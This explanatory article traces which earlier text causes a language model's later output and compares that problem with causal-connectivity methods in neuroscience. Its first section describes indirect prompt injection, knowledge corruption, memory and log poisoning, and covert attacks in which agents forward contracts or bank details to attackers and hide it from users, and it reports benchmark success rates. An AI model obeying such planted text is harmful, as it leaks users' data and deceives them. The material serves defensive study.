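# Tracing Which Earlier Text Causes a Language Model's Later Behavior

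## What does it mean for earlier text to cause later behavior?

Context attribution is the task of working out which parts of a language model's input led to a particular part of its output. A language model is a program that continues text, and the text it continues is called its context. The context consists of the user's request, any documents, web pages and tool results that the surrounding software adds, and everything the model has written so far. People other than the user often wrote most of it, especially when the model is an agent, which is a language model that calls tools such as a mail client or a database to carry out a task. If an agent sends a file to a stranger, an investigator has to find the span (the sentence, document or tool result) that led the agent to do this, in a context that may be as long as several books.

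Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they try to infer which neurons drive which others. Language models are easier to study in one respect, because an investigator can rerun a context with only one sentence changed, which nobody can do with a living brain. Such reruns also give us a workable way to define cause.

### From context to next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

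Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the design as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers adds further vectors to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. For position *i*, a head computes a weight *a*ᵢⱼ for each position *j* up to and including *i*. The weights add up to one, and the head adds to position *i* the sum

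Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ *W*,

where *x*ⱼ is the residual stream at position *j* and *W* is a matrix that the model learned in training. A feedforward network in the same layer then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix, *U*, turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

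Since only attention heads move information across positions, whatever an email contributes to a later word has to pass through them. It can do so by many routes. Ferrando and colleagues work through a toy model with two layers, one stripped-down head in each and no feedforward networks, whose output splits into four terms:

*f*(*x*) = *xU* + *xW*₁*U* + *xW*₂*U* + *xW*₁*W*₂*U*.

The first path runs directly from the input to the output, the next two pass through one head each, and the last passes through both heads in turn. A model with dozens of layers and many heads per layer has an enormous number of such paths.

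### Cause as the result of an intervention

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize five messages. The third, from an outside sender, contains some pleasantries and an instruction to forward a contract to an address the user has never seen. The other four are ordinary. The assistant reads the messages, writes a few sentences of reasoning, forwards the contract and returns a summary.

A span of earlier text caused an output if changing only that span would have changed the output. To test the instruction in message three, the investigator deletes it, reruns the assistant and checks whether the assistant still forwards the contract. Models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a single rerun is weak evidence. It is better to compare the probability of forwarding with and without the instruction.

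This definition counts many pieces of text as causes. Deleting the user's request would also keep the contract from being sent, because the assistant would never open the mailbox. So would deleting the line in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that gives the assistant a tool for sending mail. Which of these causes deserves the blame depends on who was entitled to decide where the contract went, and no causal test can settle that.

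The answer also depends on what replaces the span. Deleting all of message three leaves four messages, so the summary changes for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Deleting only the instruction isolates its effect better. Replacing it with a harmless instruction, such as "please reply by Friday", tests whether this particular instruction mattered or whether any instruction would have distracted the assistant. An investigator could also keep the instruction and change only the address. The assistant would then still forward the contract, but to somebody else, which would show that the address determined where the contract went but had no effect on whether it was sent.

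The choice of output matters as much as the choice of replacement. *Will the User Ever Know?*, a 2026 study of covert injection, examines cases in which an agent carries out an attacker's action but its final response shows no trace of it. Whether this happens tends to depend on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. In these cases, the planted instruction has a large effect on the tool calls but no visible effect on the final response. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the tool the attacker wanted counted as success, but 1.2% when Shaw checked what the agent had done with the tool. Most of the difference came from agents that ran a legitimate database query as part of the user's task. They would have run it without the planted text, so a comparison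 with clean runs would have exposed the error. Reasonable measures can also disagree, though by less. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, a language model judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

"With the rest held fixed" hides a further choice. The assistant wrote some reasoning between reading message three and forwarding the contract, and that reasoning is now part of the context too. If the investigator deletes the instruction and lets the assistant write its reasoning afresh, the change in the output is the total effect. If the old reasoning stays in place, the change is the direct effect, meaning whatever the instruction contributes other than through the reasoning. The part that travels through the reasoning is the mediated effect. With invented numbers, the probability of forwarding might look like this:

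| | Reasoning written with the instruction present | Reasoning written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in message three | 90% | 20% |
| Instruction deleted | 60% | 1% |

The total effect is 89 percentage points (90 minus 1). Deleting the instruction first and then replacing the reasoning splits it into a direct effect of 30 points and a mediated effect of 59. Replacing the reasoning first gives a direct effect of 19 points and a mediated effect of 70. Both splits are valid. They differ because the instruction and the reasoning reinforce each other, and the 11 points that depend on both count toward whichever one the investigator changes first. The same arithmetic applies when the mediator is an attention head or a layer inside the model.

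Deletion tests whether a span was necessary. Ferrando and colleagues describe the simplest version, which removes one token and records the change in the output's probability. They conclude that the token has no influence if nothing changes, but this can be wrong when a context repeats itself. If messages three and five both contain the instruction, deleting either one may change nothing, even though either would have been sufficient to make the model send the contract if placed alone among ordinary messages. A span can also be necessary without being sufficient. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, broke malicious instructions into fragments, scattered them over several log entries and reported that the attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time. If such an attack needs all its fragments, a test that inserts them one at a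 time into a clean log will detect no effect.

### Kinds of planted text

Direct prompt injection puts an attacker's instruction into the prompt, where the user's own words go. Indirect prompt injection puts it into outside content that the model reads while doing a user's task, as in message three. An attacker can do this without access to the model, by sending an email or editing a shared file. Shaw describes a vendor checklist with a comment, hidden from human readers, that instructs the agent to look up the vendors' bank accounts and mail them to an outside address. The system prompt, the user's words and the retrieved file all reach the model as one stream of tokens, so nothing in the architecture distinguishes the comment from a real request. Developers have defended against direct injection more successfully. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives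 figures from October 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection.

Knowledge corruption plants a false fact instead of an instruction. Message three might falsely mention that the client's legal department has a new address, and the assistant might use that address the next time the user asks it to send a contract. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) argue that many such cases are indirect injection, because whether text is an attack depends on its source's authority, not on whether it is phrased as a command. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the figure as $1,074.99. The buyer has no authority over that number, so the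 false figure is an injection even though it isn't an instruction. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, a lie in the buyer's evidence would be only misinformation. Outside content also sometimes contains instructions that an agent should follow because the user's task depends on them.

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in something that lasts, such as the notes an agent keeps between sessions, and the text takes effect when the model reads it during a later and perhaps unrelated task. Karanjai and colleagues tested closely related attacks that use logs. An outsider causes a server to record a malicious string, and a model reads it when a security analyst later asks about the logs. Intact strings of this kind succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models.

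Hidden conditioning is the broadest category and can occur without an attacker. It covers any influence from earlier text that does not look like an instruction, and any influence missing from the model's explanation of its output. For example, the cheerful tone of message two might cause the assistant to put that message at the top of the summary, while the assistant's stated reason for the order is urgency.

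### How often current models obey

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a documented case with the same outcome as the email example. Cross describes it as a demonstration that indirect injection could extract data without any action by the user. Such a vulnerability shows that the attack was possible but not how often anyone used it.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) measures how often agents follow an attacker's instructions placed in tool results. The company tested its own model, Beam, and ten others on two sets of simulated tasks. In every attacked episode, one tool result, such as the body of an email, contained a fixed message, written as if by the user, with a request to carry out the attacker's goal first, for example by forwarding a security code to an outside address. The attack success rate, the share of these episodes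 in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, ranged from 0% on both sets for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 43.4% and 45.4% for Inkling 1T. Eight of the eleven models stayed at or below 3.1% on the first set. One of those eight, Nemotron 3 Ultra, finished only about 61% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack, so its low rate partly reflects how often it fails to complete tasks in general.

These are rates for a single message that never adapts to its target. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security company's undated benchmark of longer business tasks with attacks modeled on real ones, gives a very different picture of the same models:

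| Model | Reflection AI, first set | Reflection AI, second set | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% | 72.9% |

PromptArmor has a commercial interest in reporting high rates, but its results are consistent with an outside test that Reflection AI commissioned. In that test, an automated attacker with up to 200 attempts per scenario rarely succeeded on any one attempt but succeeded at least once in most scenarios. Among closed models, PromptArmor's rates range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. That range makes it hard to defend a general claim that current models do or do not obey planted instructions.

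Reflection AI's data also include an example of one span changing the effect of another. Inkling 1T's rate on the first set fell from 43.4% to 1.1% when the developer's prompt included a short policy that the agent should treat tool outputs as data. The planted message used the same template in both conditions.

### Suspicious text and decisive text

Tracing starts from a particular output and works back to whatever earlier text caused it. This differs from detecting text that looks like an attack. A detector classifies a piece of text by its appearance, perhaps with some of the surrounding text, and can do so before the model has produced any output.

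Suspicious text often has no effect on what a model does. Shaw re-examined an open model that earlier work had reported as falling for 62.8% of attacks. After errors in the test were corrected, the model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none of them. A good detector would have correctly flagged the text in those 41 attacks, but there would have been no resulting action to trace. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label transcripts of two agents under attack, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5 showed no observable engagement with the planted content in 61.5% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed none in 43.4%. Such labels miss any influence too weak to change a visible step, so these percentages are upper bounds on the share of runs in which the planted content had no effect.

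Ordinary-looking text can determine whether an attack succeeds. In each of 90 cases, Zhang and colleagues held fixed the task, the attacker, the location of the planted text and the intended harm, and varied only the text's content. Some versions stated the attacker's objective outright ("Issue a refund of $1,074.99"). Others asserted a false rule, a false limit on the available actions or a false state of affairs. Across five models, none among the strongest of late 2026, the overt objectives succeeded 15.0% of the time, false rules 21.2%, false limits 19.0% and false states 18.6%.

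A defense that uses a language model to find and delete injections widened the gap. In tests with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the overt objectives, but only 26% to 34% of the texts that misstated the current situation or the meaning of something the agent had observed. When the defense missed these misstatements, GLM-5 still followed them in 14.4% of cases, compared with 10.7% when there was no defense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 10.7% of cases, compared with 13.3% when there was no defense.

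## What can be inferred from recordings of a brain alone?

Neuroscientists can't rerun a brain, so they usually have only recordings to work from, such as the times of spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire) picked up by electrodes, voltages at the scalp, or changes in blood oxygen measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). They are like an investigator who has the transcript of an agent's session but no access to the model. Every method for inferring causes from such recordings depends on assumptions, and researchers have tested some of these methods on a small circuit whose wiring they already knew.

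### Wiring, dependence and influence

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring of a nervous system, meaning which neurons form synapses (junctions that carry signals) onto which others. Biswas and Shlizerman (2022), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, represent it as a graph with weighted arrows, where a weight can be, for example, the number of synapses from one neuron to another. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, whose whole nervous system researchers reconstructed in the mid-1980s, it is still unclear what most of the connections do. One reason is that chemicals in the nervous system can make the same wiring produce different behavior.

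Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of two parts of a nervous system, whatever the cause of that dependence. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one part on another. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, add that functional connectivity relates the measurements themselves, while effective connectivity relates the hidden neuronal states that generated them. Estimating effective connectivity therefore requires an explicit model of how those states produce the data.

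Functional connectivity can differ from both the wiring and the causal influence between neurons. Two neurons that both receive input from a third may fire together without influencing each other. A synapse onto a neuron that other inputs keep silent is part of the wiring, but may have no visible effect on the recorded spikes. An analyst can also use the order of events to give functional connectivity a direction, since causes come before their effects. Granger causality is the main directed measure.

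### Prediction in place of intervention

The economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that a signal X is causal for a signal Z if X's past improves the prediction of Z beyond what Z's own past allows. Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues (2008), in *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks*, give the usual measure as a log ratio of two variances:

*F*(X→Z) = ln [ variance of the error when predicting Z from Z's past ÷ variance of the error when predicting Z from the pasts of Z and X ].

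The predictions normally come from linear regressions on a fixed number of earlier time steps. If X's past doesn't improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and the score is 0. A conditional version adds the past of a third signal to both predictions, which tests whether X's past still improves the prediction when the third signal's past is included.

Transfer entropy expresses the same idea in terms of information. Schreiber introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) because the existing measure, mutual information with a time delay, could not separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or common inputs. It is the average of

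log [ *p*(*z*ₜ | past of Z, past of X) ÷ *p*(*z*ₜ | past of Z) ],

where *p* is the probability of Z's next value. Transfer entropy is zero exactly when X's past carries no information about Z's next value that Z's own past lacks. It does not require a linear model, or any particular model.

For Gaussian variables, transfer entropy reduces to Granger causality, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009). The entropy of a Gaussian variable is ½ ln(2π*e* × variance), and transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies, which is half the log ratio in Granger's formula. Barnett et al. also gave a practical reason to prefer the Granger form. Statisticians know how its estimates behave in large samples, but Barnett et al. knew of no such general result for transfer entropy, which makes its significance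 hard to test.

Neither quantity clearly measures a flow from one place to another. Suppose X fires at random half the time, and Z fires exactly when only one of X and Z fired one step earlier. Neither X's past nor Z's past alone helps predict Z's next step, but together they determine it. The transfer entropy from X to Z is one bit, even though that bit comes from the two pasts combined. *Information Flows?* (2015) rejects transfer entropy as a measure of information flow because it credits a source with influences that have no single location, as in this example.

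### A chain of three neurons

A small example shows what the Granger score can establish. Let X be random noise with a variance of 1, and let

Y(*t*) = 0.8 X(*t*−1) + noise,
Z(*t*) = 0.8 Y(*t*−1) + noise,

where both noises are independent and also have a variance of 1. X drives Y and Y drives Z, but X has no connection to Z. The variance of Y is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64, and the variance of Z is 0.64 × 1.64 + 1 = 2.0496. None of the three signals has any memory, so Z's own past does nothing to predict it.

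Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z(*t*) = 0.64 X(*t*−2) + 0.8 × (Y's noise) + (Z's noise). An analyst who knows X's past can remove the first term, and one who knows Y's past can remove everything except Z's own noise.

| Signals whose past the analyst uses to predict Z | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Z | 2.0496 |
| Z and X | 1.64 |
| Z and Y | 1 |
| Z, X and Y | 1 |

The pairwise Granger causality from X to Z is ln(2.0496 / 1.64), or about 0.22. Conditioned on Y, it is ln(1 / 1) = 0.

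Cadotte and colleagues call the pairwise link between X and Z in such a chain erroneous because no synapse connects the two neurons, but they acknowledge that X influences Z through Y. If an experimenter raised X by one unit, Z would rise by 0.64 units on average two steps later, which is the total effect of X on Z. The direct effect is zero, because Z would not change if the experimenter also held Y fixed. The pairwise score is therefore wrong only as a claim about wiring. It would also be wrong to conclude from the conditional score of zero that X does not matter to Z.

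The result also depends on how far back the analyst looks. X takes two steps to reach Z, so a test that uses only the previous step gives a pairwise score of 0. The one-step transfer entropy in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) would therefore miss the influence.

Conditioning works here because Y is in the recording. Suppose instead that an unrecorded neuron D, again random noise with a variance of 1, drives X after one step and Z after two, each with a coefficient of 0.8 and independent noise of unit variance. X and Z don't influence each other, but X's last value carries information about the input about to reach Z. Knowing X's past cuts the error variance for Z from 1.64 to about 1.39, which gives a Granger score of about 0.17. Conditioning on a recorded neuron Y that is unrelated to D leaves the score at 0.17. Only recording D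 and conditioning on it would bring the score to zero. Both the pairwise and conditional tests therefore indicate an influence from X to Z, yet silencing X would leave Z unchanged. Cekic, Grandjean and Renaud (2017), in *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience*, give this case as the reason Granger causality need not be true causality.

No recording of a brain covers every neuron, so an analyst can never completely rule out such a driver. Even a recorded driver can produce false links if the analyst leaves it out of the calculation. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) gives exact results for simulated Gaussian networks shaped like branching trees, where transfer entropy without suitable conditioning implies many links that do not exist.

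### Tests on a crab's stomach circuit

The pyloric circuit of the crab *Cancer borealis*, which drives rhythmic movements of the stomach, is one of the few circuits in which researchers can compare inferences from recordings with known wiring. Its three main groups of neurons, PD, LP and PY, repeatedly fire bursts in that order. Of the six possible directed connections between the groups, only the one from PY to PD is missing. All the chemical synapses are inhibitory, meaning that activity in one neuron suppresses the neurons it connects to.

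Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, applied Granger analysis to three- to ten-second recordings from four crabs. In all four, they found a circle of links from PD to LP, LP to PY, and PY to PD. Two of these links match real synapses, but the third does not, and the circle leaves out three real synapses.

The researchers attribute the false link from PY to PD to the rhythm. PD belongs to a group of pacemaker neurons that burst on their own schedule, and its burst always follows PY's after a predictable delay, so PY's activity helps to predict PD's without causing it. The link is not a mediated effect like the one from X to Z, because the analysis looked back only 400 milliseconds, which the researchers judged too short for an influence to travel from PY to PD by way of LP. A longer window may remove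 real links along with false ones, because once it covers a full cycle, each neuron's own past predicts its future so well that no other neuron can improve the prediction.

To test this explanation, Kispersky and colleagues simulated three irregularly firing neurons with the same wiring. The false link disappeared. Four of the five real connections were statistically significant, and the fifth narrowly missed (*P* = 0.06). They then computed Granger scores for 84 more realistic model circuits with synapses of widely varying strength. Synaptic strength explained at most 5% of the variation in the score for any connection. The score for the nonexistent connection from PY to PD averaged 0.22 in models with a regular pyloric rhythm and 0.15 in the less regular ones.

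Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, expect the problem to be worse in vertebrates because their circuits contain redundant neurons and keep producing the same pattern when some neurons fail. This is a prediction from the crab result, not a test of it, but the reasoning is similar to that for two emails containing the same instruction. A pattern that does not depend on any single connection is poor evidence about which connections exist.

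Two years later a group that included all three of the original researchers recovered the wiring from spikes alone. Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013), in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity Alone*, made two changes. Instead of smoothing the spikes into a firing rate and fitting a linear regression, they modeled the probability of a spike in each small slice of time:

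P(spike in PD) = *s*(baseline + effect of PD's past spikes + effect of LP's past spikes + effect of PY's past spikes),

where *s* is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each effect is a curve, which the researchers estimated from the data, describing how much one past spike raises or lowers the chance of a new one at each delay. A linear model handles inhibition badly because strong inhibition makes it predict negative firing rates.

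Gerhard and colleagues also changed how they defined the strength of a connection. Instead of a Granger score, which measures how much a neuron's past improves the fit, they used the net area under the curve, which measures how strongly one neuron's spikes change the other's firing. With more than about 15 seconds of data, all six possible connections were highly significant, including the one that does not exist, so significance could not distinguish it from the real ones.

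Both changes were necessary. The table shows in how many of the four recordings the nonexistent connection ranked weakest of the six.

| | Strength as area under the curve | Strength as Granger score |
|---|---|---|
| Spike probability model | 4 | 0 |
| Linear firing-rate model | 2 | No setting recovered the wiring |

The method gives every possible connection some strength, so an analyst needs a threshold to decide which ones are real. Gerhard and colleagues chose theirs using prior knowledge of roughly how many connections to expect. They also knew the circuit's actual connections while developing the method, and all four recordings came from the same kind of circuit. They argue that unrecorded neurons are unlikely to matter here because the three groups can sustain the rhythm by themselves, an advantage that a patch of cortex would not have.

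The area under the curve also depends on both the strength of an input and the sensitivity of the neuron that receives it. When the researchers applied picrotoxin, a drug that blocks many of the circuit's synapses, the five real couplings shrank by 85% on average, as they should. But when they applied cesium chloride, which blocks a current inside the neurons without affecting the synapses, the estimated couplings grew several times stronger, because the drug had made the receiving neurons less able to rebound from inhibition.

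### A dispute over what Granger causality measures

In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a critique of Granger causality in neuroscience, focusing on the version that breaks the score down by frequency. The argument came from Stokes's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data* (2015). Part of it concerns the common practice of estimating the score by fitting one regression that includes the source and a separate one that leaves it out. Even if the first regression can describe the full system exactly with a few time steps, the second generally needs infinitely many. A short regression is then biased and a long one is unstable, so the scores can have spurious peaks or fall below zero, which a true Granger score cannot do.

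Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017) replied in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* that analysts could already solve this problem by fitting only the full model and deriving the reduced one from it mathematically. They ran the method on 10,000 simulations of Stokes and Purdon's example, and the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017) independently obtained the same result in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*. Stokes and Purdon (2017) accepted the correction in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al.*, but noted that many analysts still fit two separate models.

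Their other objection is that the score does not reflect the receiver's dynamics. Suppose Z in the chain now has a memory, so that Z(*t*) = 0.9 Z(*t*−1) + 0.8 Y(*t*−1) + noise. Its variance rises from about 2 to almost 11, because each input now affects Z for many steps. Yet the pairwise score from Y to Z stays at ln(2.0496), or about 0.72, because Z's own past accounts for these lingering effects and they appear in neither error variance. Faes and colleagues confirmed the frequency version of this result, finding the same causality curve whether the receiver resonated at 10, 30 or 50 Hz.

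Neither reply disputes the mathematics. Barnett and colleagues regard this independence as appropriate, since Granger causality measures directed functional connectivity and was never meant to describe a mechanism. Stokes and Purdon answer that neuroscientists usually want to explain an observed effect, such as an oscillation at a certain frequency, and that in practice they will read "information flow" as a statement about mechanism. Their claim about practice has some support, since researchers have compared Granger scores with synaptic strengths. As a partial remedy, Faes and colleagues propose multiplying a related causality measure by the receiver's power at each frequency, which gives the part of the receiver's activity that the source accounts for.

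### Measurement noise and models of hidden causes

The calculations so far assume exact recordings. Suppose the electrode on Y in the original chain adds noise with a variance of 1. Conditioning on this imperfect record of Y no longer removes all of X's apparent contribution to Z, so the conditional score rises from 0 to about 0.06. An analyst with enough data would wrongly conclude that X influences Z directly.

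Noise can also reverse the apparent direction of influence. In *Granger causality revisited* (2014), Friston, Bastos and colleagues simulated two brain regions in which the first influenced the second but not the reverse. With little noise, Granger analysis correctly showed a forward influence and no backward one. As they increased the noise, the forward score fell and a false backward influence appeared. This can happen when the source's activity persists from moment to moment and the recording of it is noisy. The target's past then contains extra evidence of what the source was recently doing, which helps predict what the source will do next. These errors required more noise than electrical recordings typically contain, particularly recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

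Dynamic causal modeling deals with noise by giving it a separate place in the model. It describes the brain with two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*, *θ*) + *v*,
*y* = *g*(*x*, *θ*) + *w*.

The first equation, the state equation, describes how the hidden neuronal activity *x* changes over time in response to experimental inputs *u* and random fluctuations *v*. The parameters *θ* include the strengths of the connections between regions, which are the estimates of effective connectivity. The second equation describes how the hidden activity produces the recorded data *y*, with measurement noise *w*. For fMRI, *g* has to include the slow response of blood flow to neuronal activity, which differs between regions and can make an effect appear to come before its cause. An ordinary Granger regression merges *v* and *w* into one error term.

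Researchers using this method write down several models with different connections and compare their evidence. The evidence for a model *m* is

*p*(*y* | *m*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *θ*, *m*) *p*(*θ* | *m*) d*θ*,

the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values that the model considered plausible beforehand. Extra connections spread this average over more possibilities, so they lower the evidence unless they improve the fit enough to compensate. For the three-neuron chain, a researcher would compare a model that has a direct connection from X to Z with one that lacks it. Given enough data, the simpler model should win.

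A model can also include regions that nobody recorded, so the data can count for or against the hypothesis of an unrecorded driver. Friston, Moran and Seth describe two studies of people losing consciousness under anesthesia. One used Granger causality and found stronger high-frequency coupling between two areas of the cortex. The other used dynamic causal modeling and found that models with a hidden source in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, had more evidence than models with only the recorded cortical areas.

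The comparison covers only the models that researchers specify. A hidden driver missing from all of them will distort the winning model as much as it distorts a Granger score. Barnett and colleagues therefore consider dynamic causal modeling unsuitable for exploration, and prefer Granger causality when the researcher has no specific circuit in mind. Friston and colleagues propose combining the two by fitting a dynamic causal model and then calculating Granger scores from its parameters, with the measurement noise removed. They present this as a proof of principle and test it in the most favorable case, on data simulated from the same kind of model they fit. They also point out that many combinations of parameters can produce the same statistical dependencies. When two circuits fit a recording equally well, researchers have to choose between them using prior assumptions or an intervention,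 such as stimulating or damaging part of the brain.

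## What do lesions and stimulation add?

An experimenter who controls when a neuron fires can tell apart cases that look the same in a recording. In the earlier example of the hidden driver D, stimulating X at random times would leave Z unchanged, because the extra spikes are independent of D. Silencing a neuron tests whether it is necessary for an effect, and stimulating it tests whether it is sufficient.

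Such experiments have confirmed some roles that recordings had only suggested. Certain neurons in a visual area called MT fire most when something moves in a particular direction. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* (2024) cites work in which altering these neurons' responses changed the direction of motion that subjects perceived. *Connectomes* (2026), a review of research on wiring diagrams, describes a larger goal: a causal model of how strongly each neuron affects the others, called the "effectome". Researchers can recover it only by perturbing neurons.

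### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues came close to this goal for the head of the worm *C. elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and contain a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated one neuron, usually chosen at random, for up to half a second while a microscope recorded the others. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head, counting each direction separately.

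The researchers included a trial only if the targeted neuron itself responded. For each pair, they compared the second neuron's responses with its activity in recordings without stimulation. After correcting for the large number of tests, they called a pair functionally connected if the false discovery rate was below 5%. A connected pair could fail this test if the data were too sparse or noisy, so a separate test checked whether the responses were close enough to unstimulated activity to call the pair functionally non-connected. Many pairs passed neither test. The researchers found 1,310 connected pairs, or 6%, which they consider a lower bound.

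"Connected" here refers to the total effect over every path between two neurons. The shortest wired path between connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps, so many signals probably passed through other neurons or traveled outside the wiring.

The results often disagreed with the wiring diagram. Many pairs with a direct synapse were functionally non-connected. Since a synapse count describes only the direct path, Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole wiring diagram, estimating the strength of each connection from synapse counts and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, *R*² was below zero, so the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections, improved the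 match, but it was still poor. Wrong assumptions in the simulation may explain part of the gap, but they can't explain why many directly wired pairs were functionally non-connected.

Another part of the explanation is that neurons release chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding fluid to cells they have no synapse with. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this release, and the measurements matched the anatomy somewhat better. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. Across the whole atlas, 53 pairs of neurons were connected in normal worms and non-connected in mutants, which makes them candidates for signaling entirely outside synapses.

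The worms were immobilized and came from a strain that is much less active than normal, so signals may travel differently in a healthy, moving worm. Because the laser stimulated only one neuron at a time, the atlas can't show how neurons act together.

### Lesions in combination

The same limitation affects lesion inference, which infers what a part does from what goes wrong without it. In primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reports that permanently destroying either one causes only a temporary impairment, while destroying both causes a lasting one. A researcher who tested only single lesions, after the impairment had passed, would conclude that neither structure matters. A second lesion can also reduce the harm from the first. In the Sprague effect, first described in cats, damage to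 the visual cortex impairs vision, and further damage to the superior colliculus partly restores it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a similar effect in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Twelve input neurons received a compressed version of the screen, and six output neurons represented the available actions. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. The researchers lesioned each neuron and connection separately, running 512 trials of 16 games for each.

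Silencing neuron 0 had little effect, but cutting one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection. Neuron 0 stood for "no action". An input neuron labeled −4 excited it, and the loop limited its activity. Without the loop, neuron 0 overpowered the other outputs and the network stopped playing. Cutting the connection from −4 as well restored the network's performance, because it removed the excitation that the loop had counteracted. Cutting only the connection from −4 made no particular difference, so single lesions did not reveal that this connection could do harm.

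To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Imagine starting with every part removed and restoring the parts one by one in some order. Each part changes the score by some amount when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

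*γ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ_R [ *v*(*S*ᵢ(*R*) ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*ᵢ(*R*)) ].

Here *n* is the number of parts, *R* is one of the *n*! orders, *S*ᵢ(*R*) is the set of parts that return before part *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the system's score when only the parts in *S* are intact. Parts with interchangeable roles receive equal values, and a part that never changes the score receives zero. The values add up to the intact system's score minus the score with everything removed.

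The table applies the formula to three imaginary systems, each with two parts, A and B. A system scores 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The third system is a simplified version of the loop (A) and the connection from −4 (B).

| | Drop if only A is removed | Drop if only B is removed | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
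| Both parts are necessary | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | +1 |
| B causes failure unless A is present | 1 | 0 | ½ | −½ | +1 |

Single lesions miss both parts of the first system and the harmful part of the third. The Shapley value detects these parts, but A's score is the same in all three systems even though A does something different in each. The last column helps to distinguish the systems by showing the joint contribution of A and B minus what each contributes when the other is missing, so redundant parts get a negative number. In the Space Invaders network, the loop and the connection from −4 had the largest positive interaction of any pair.

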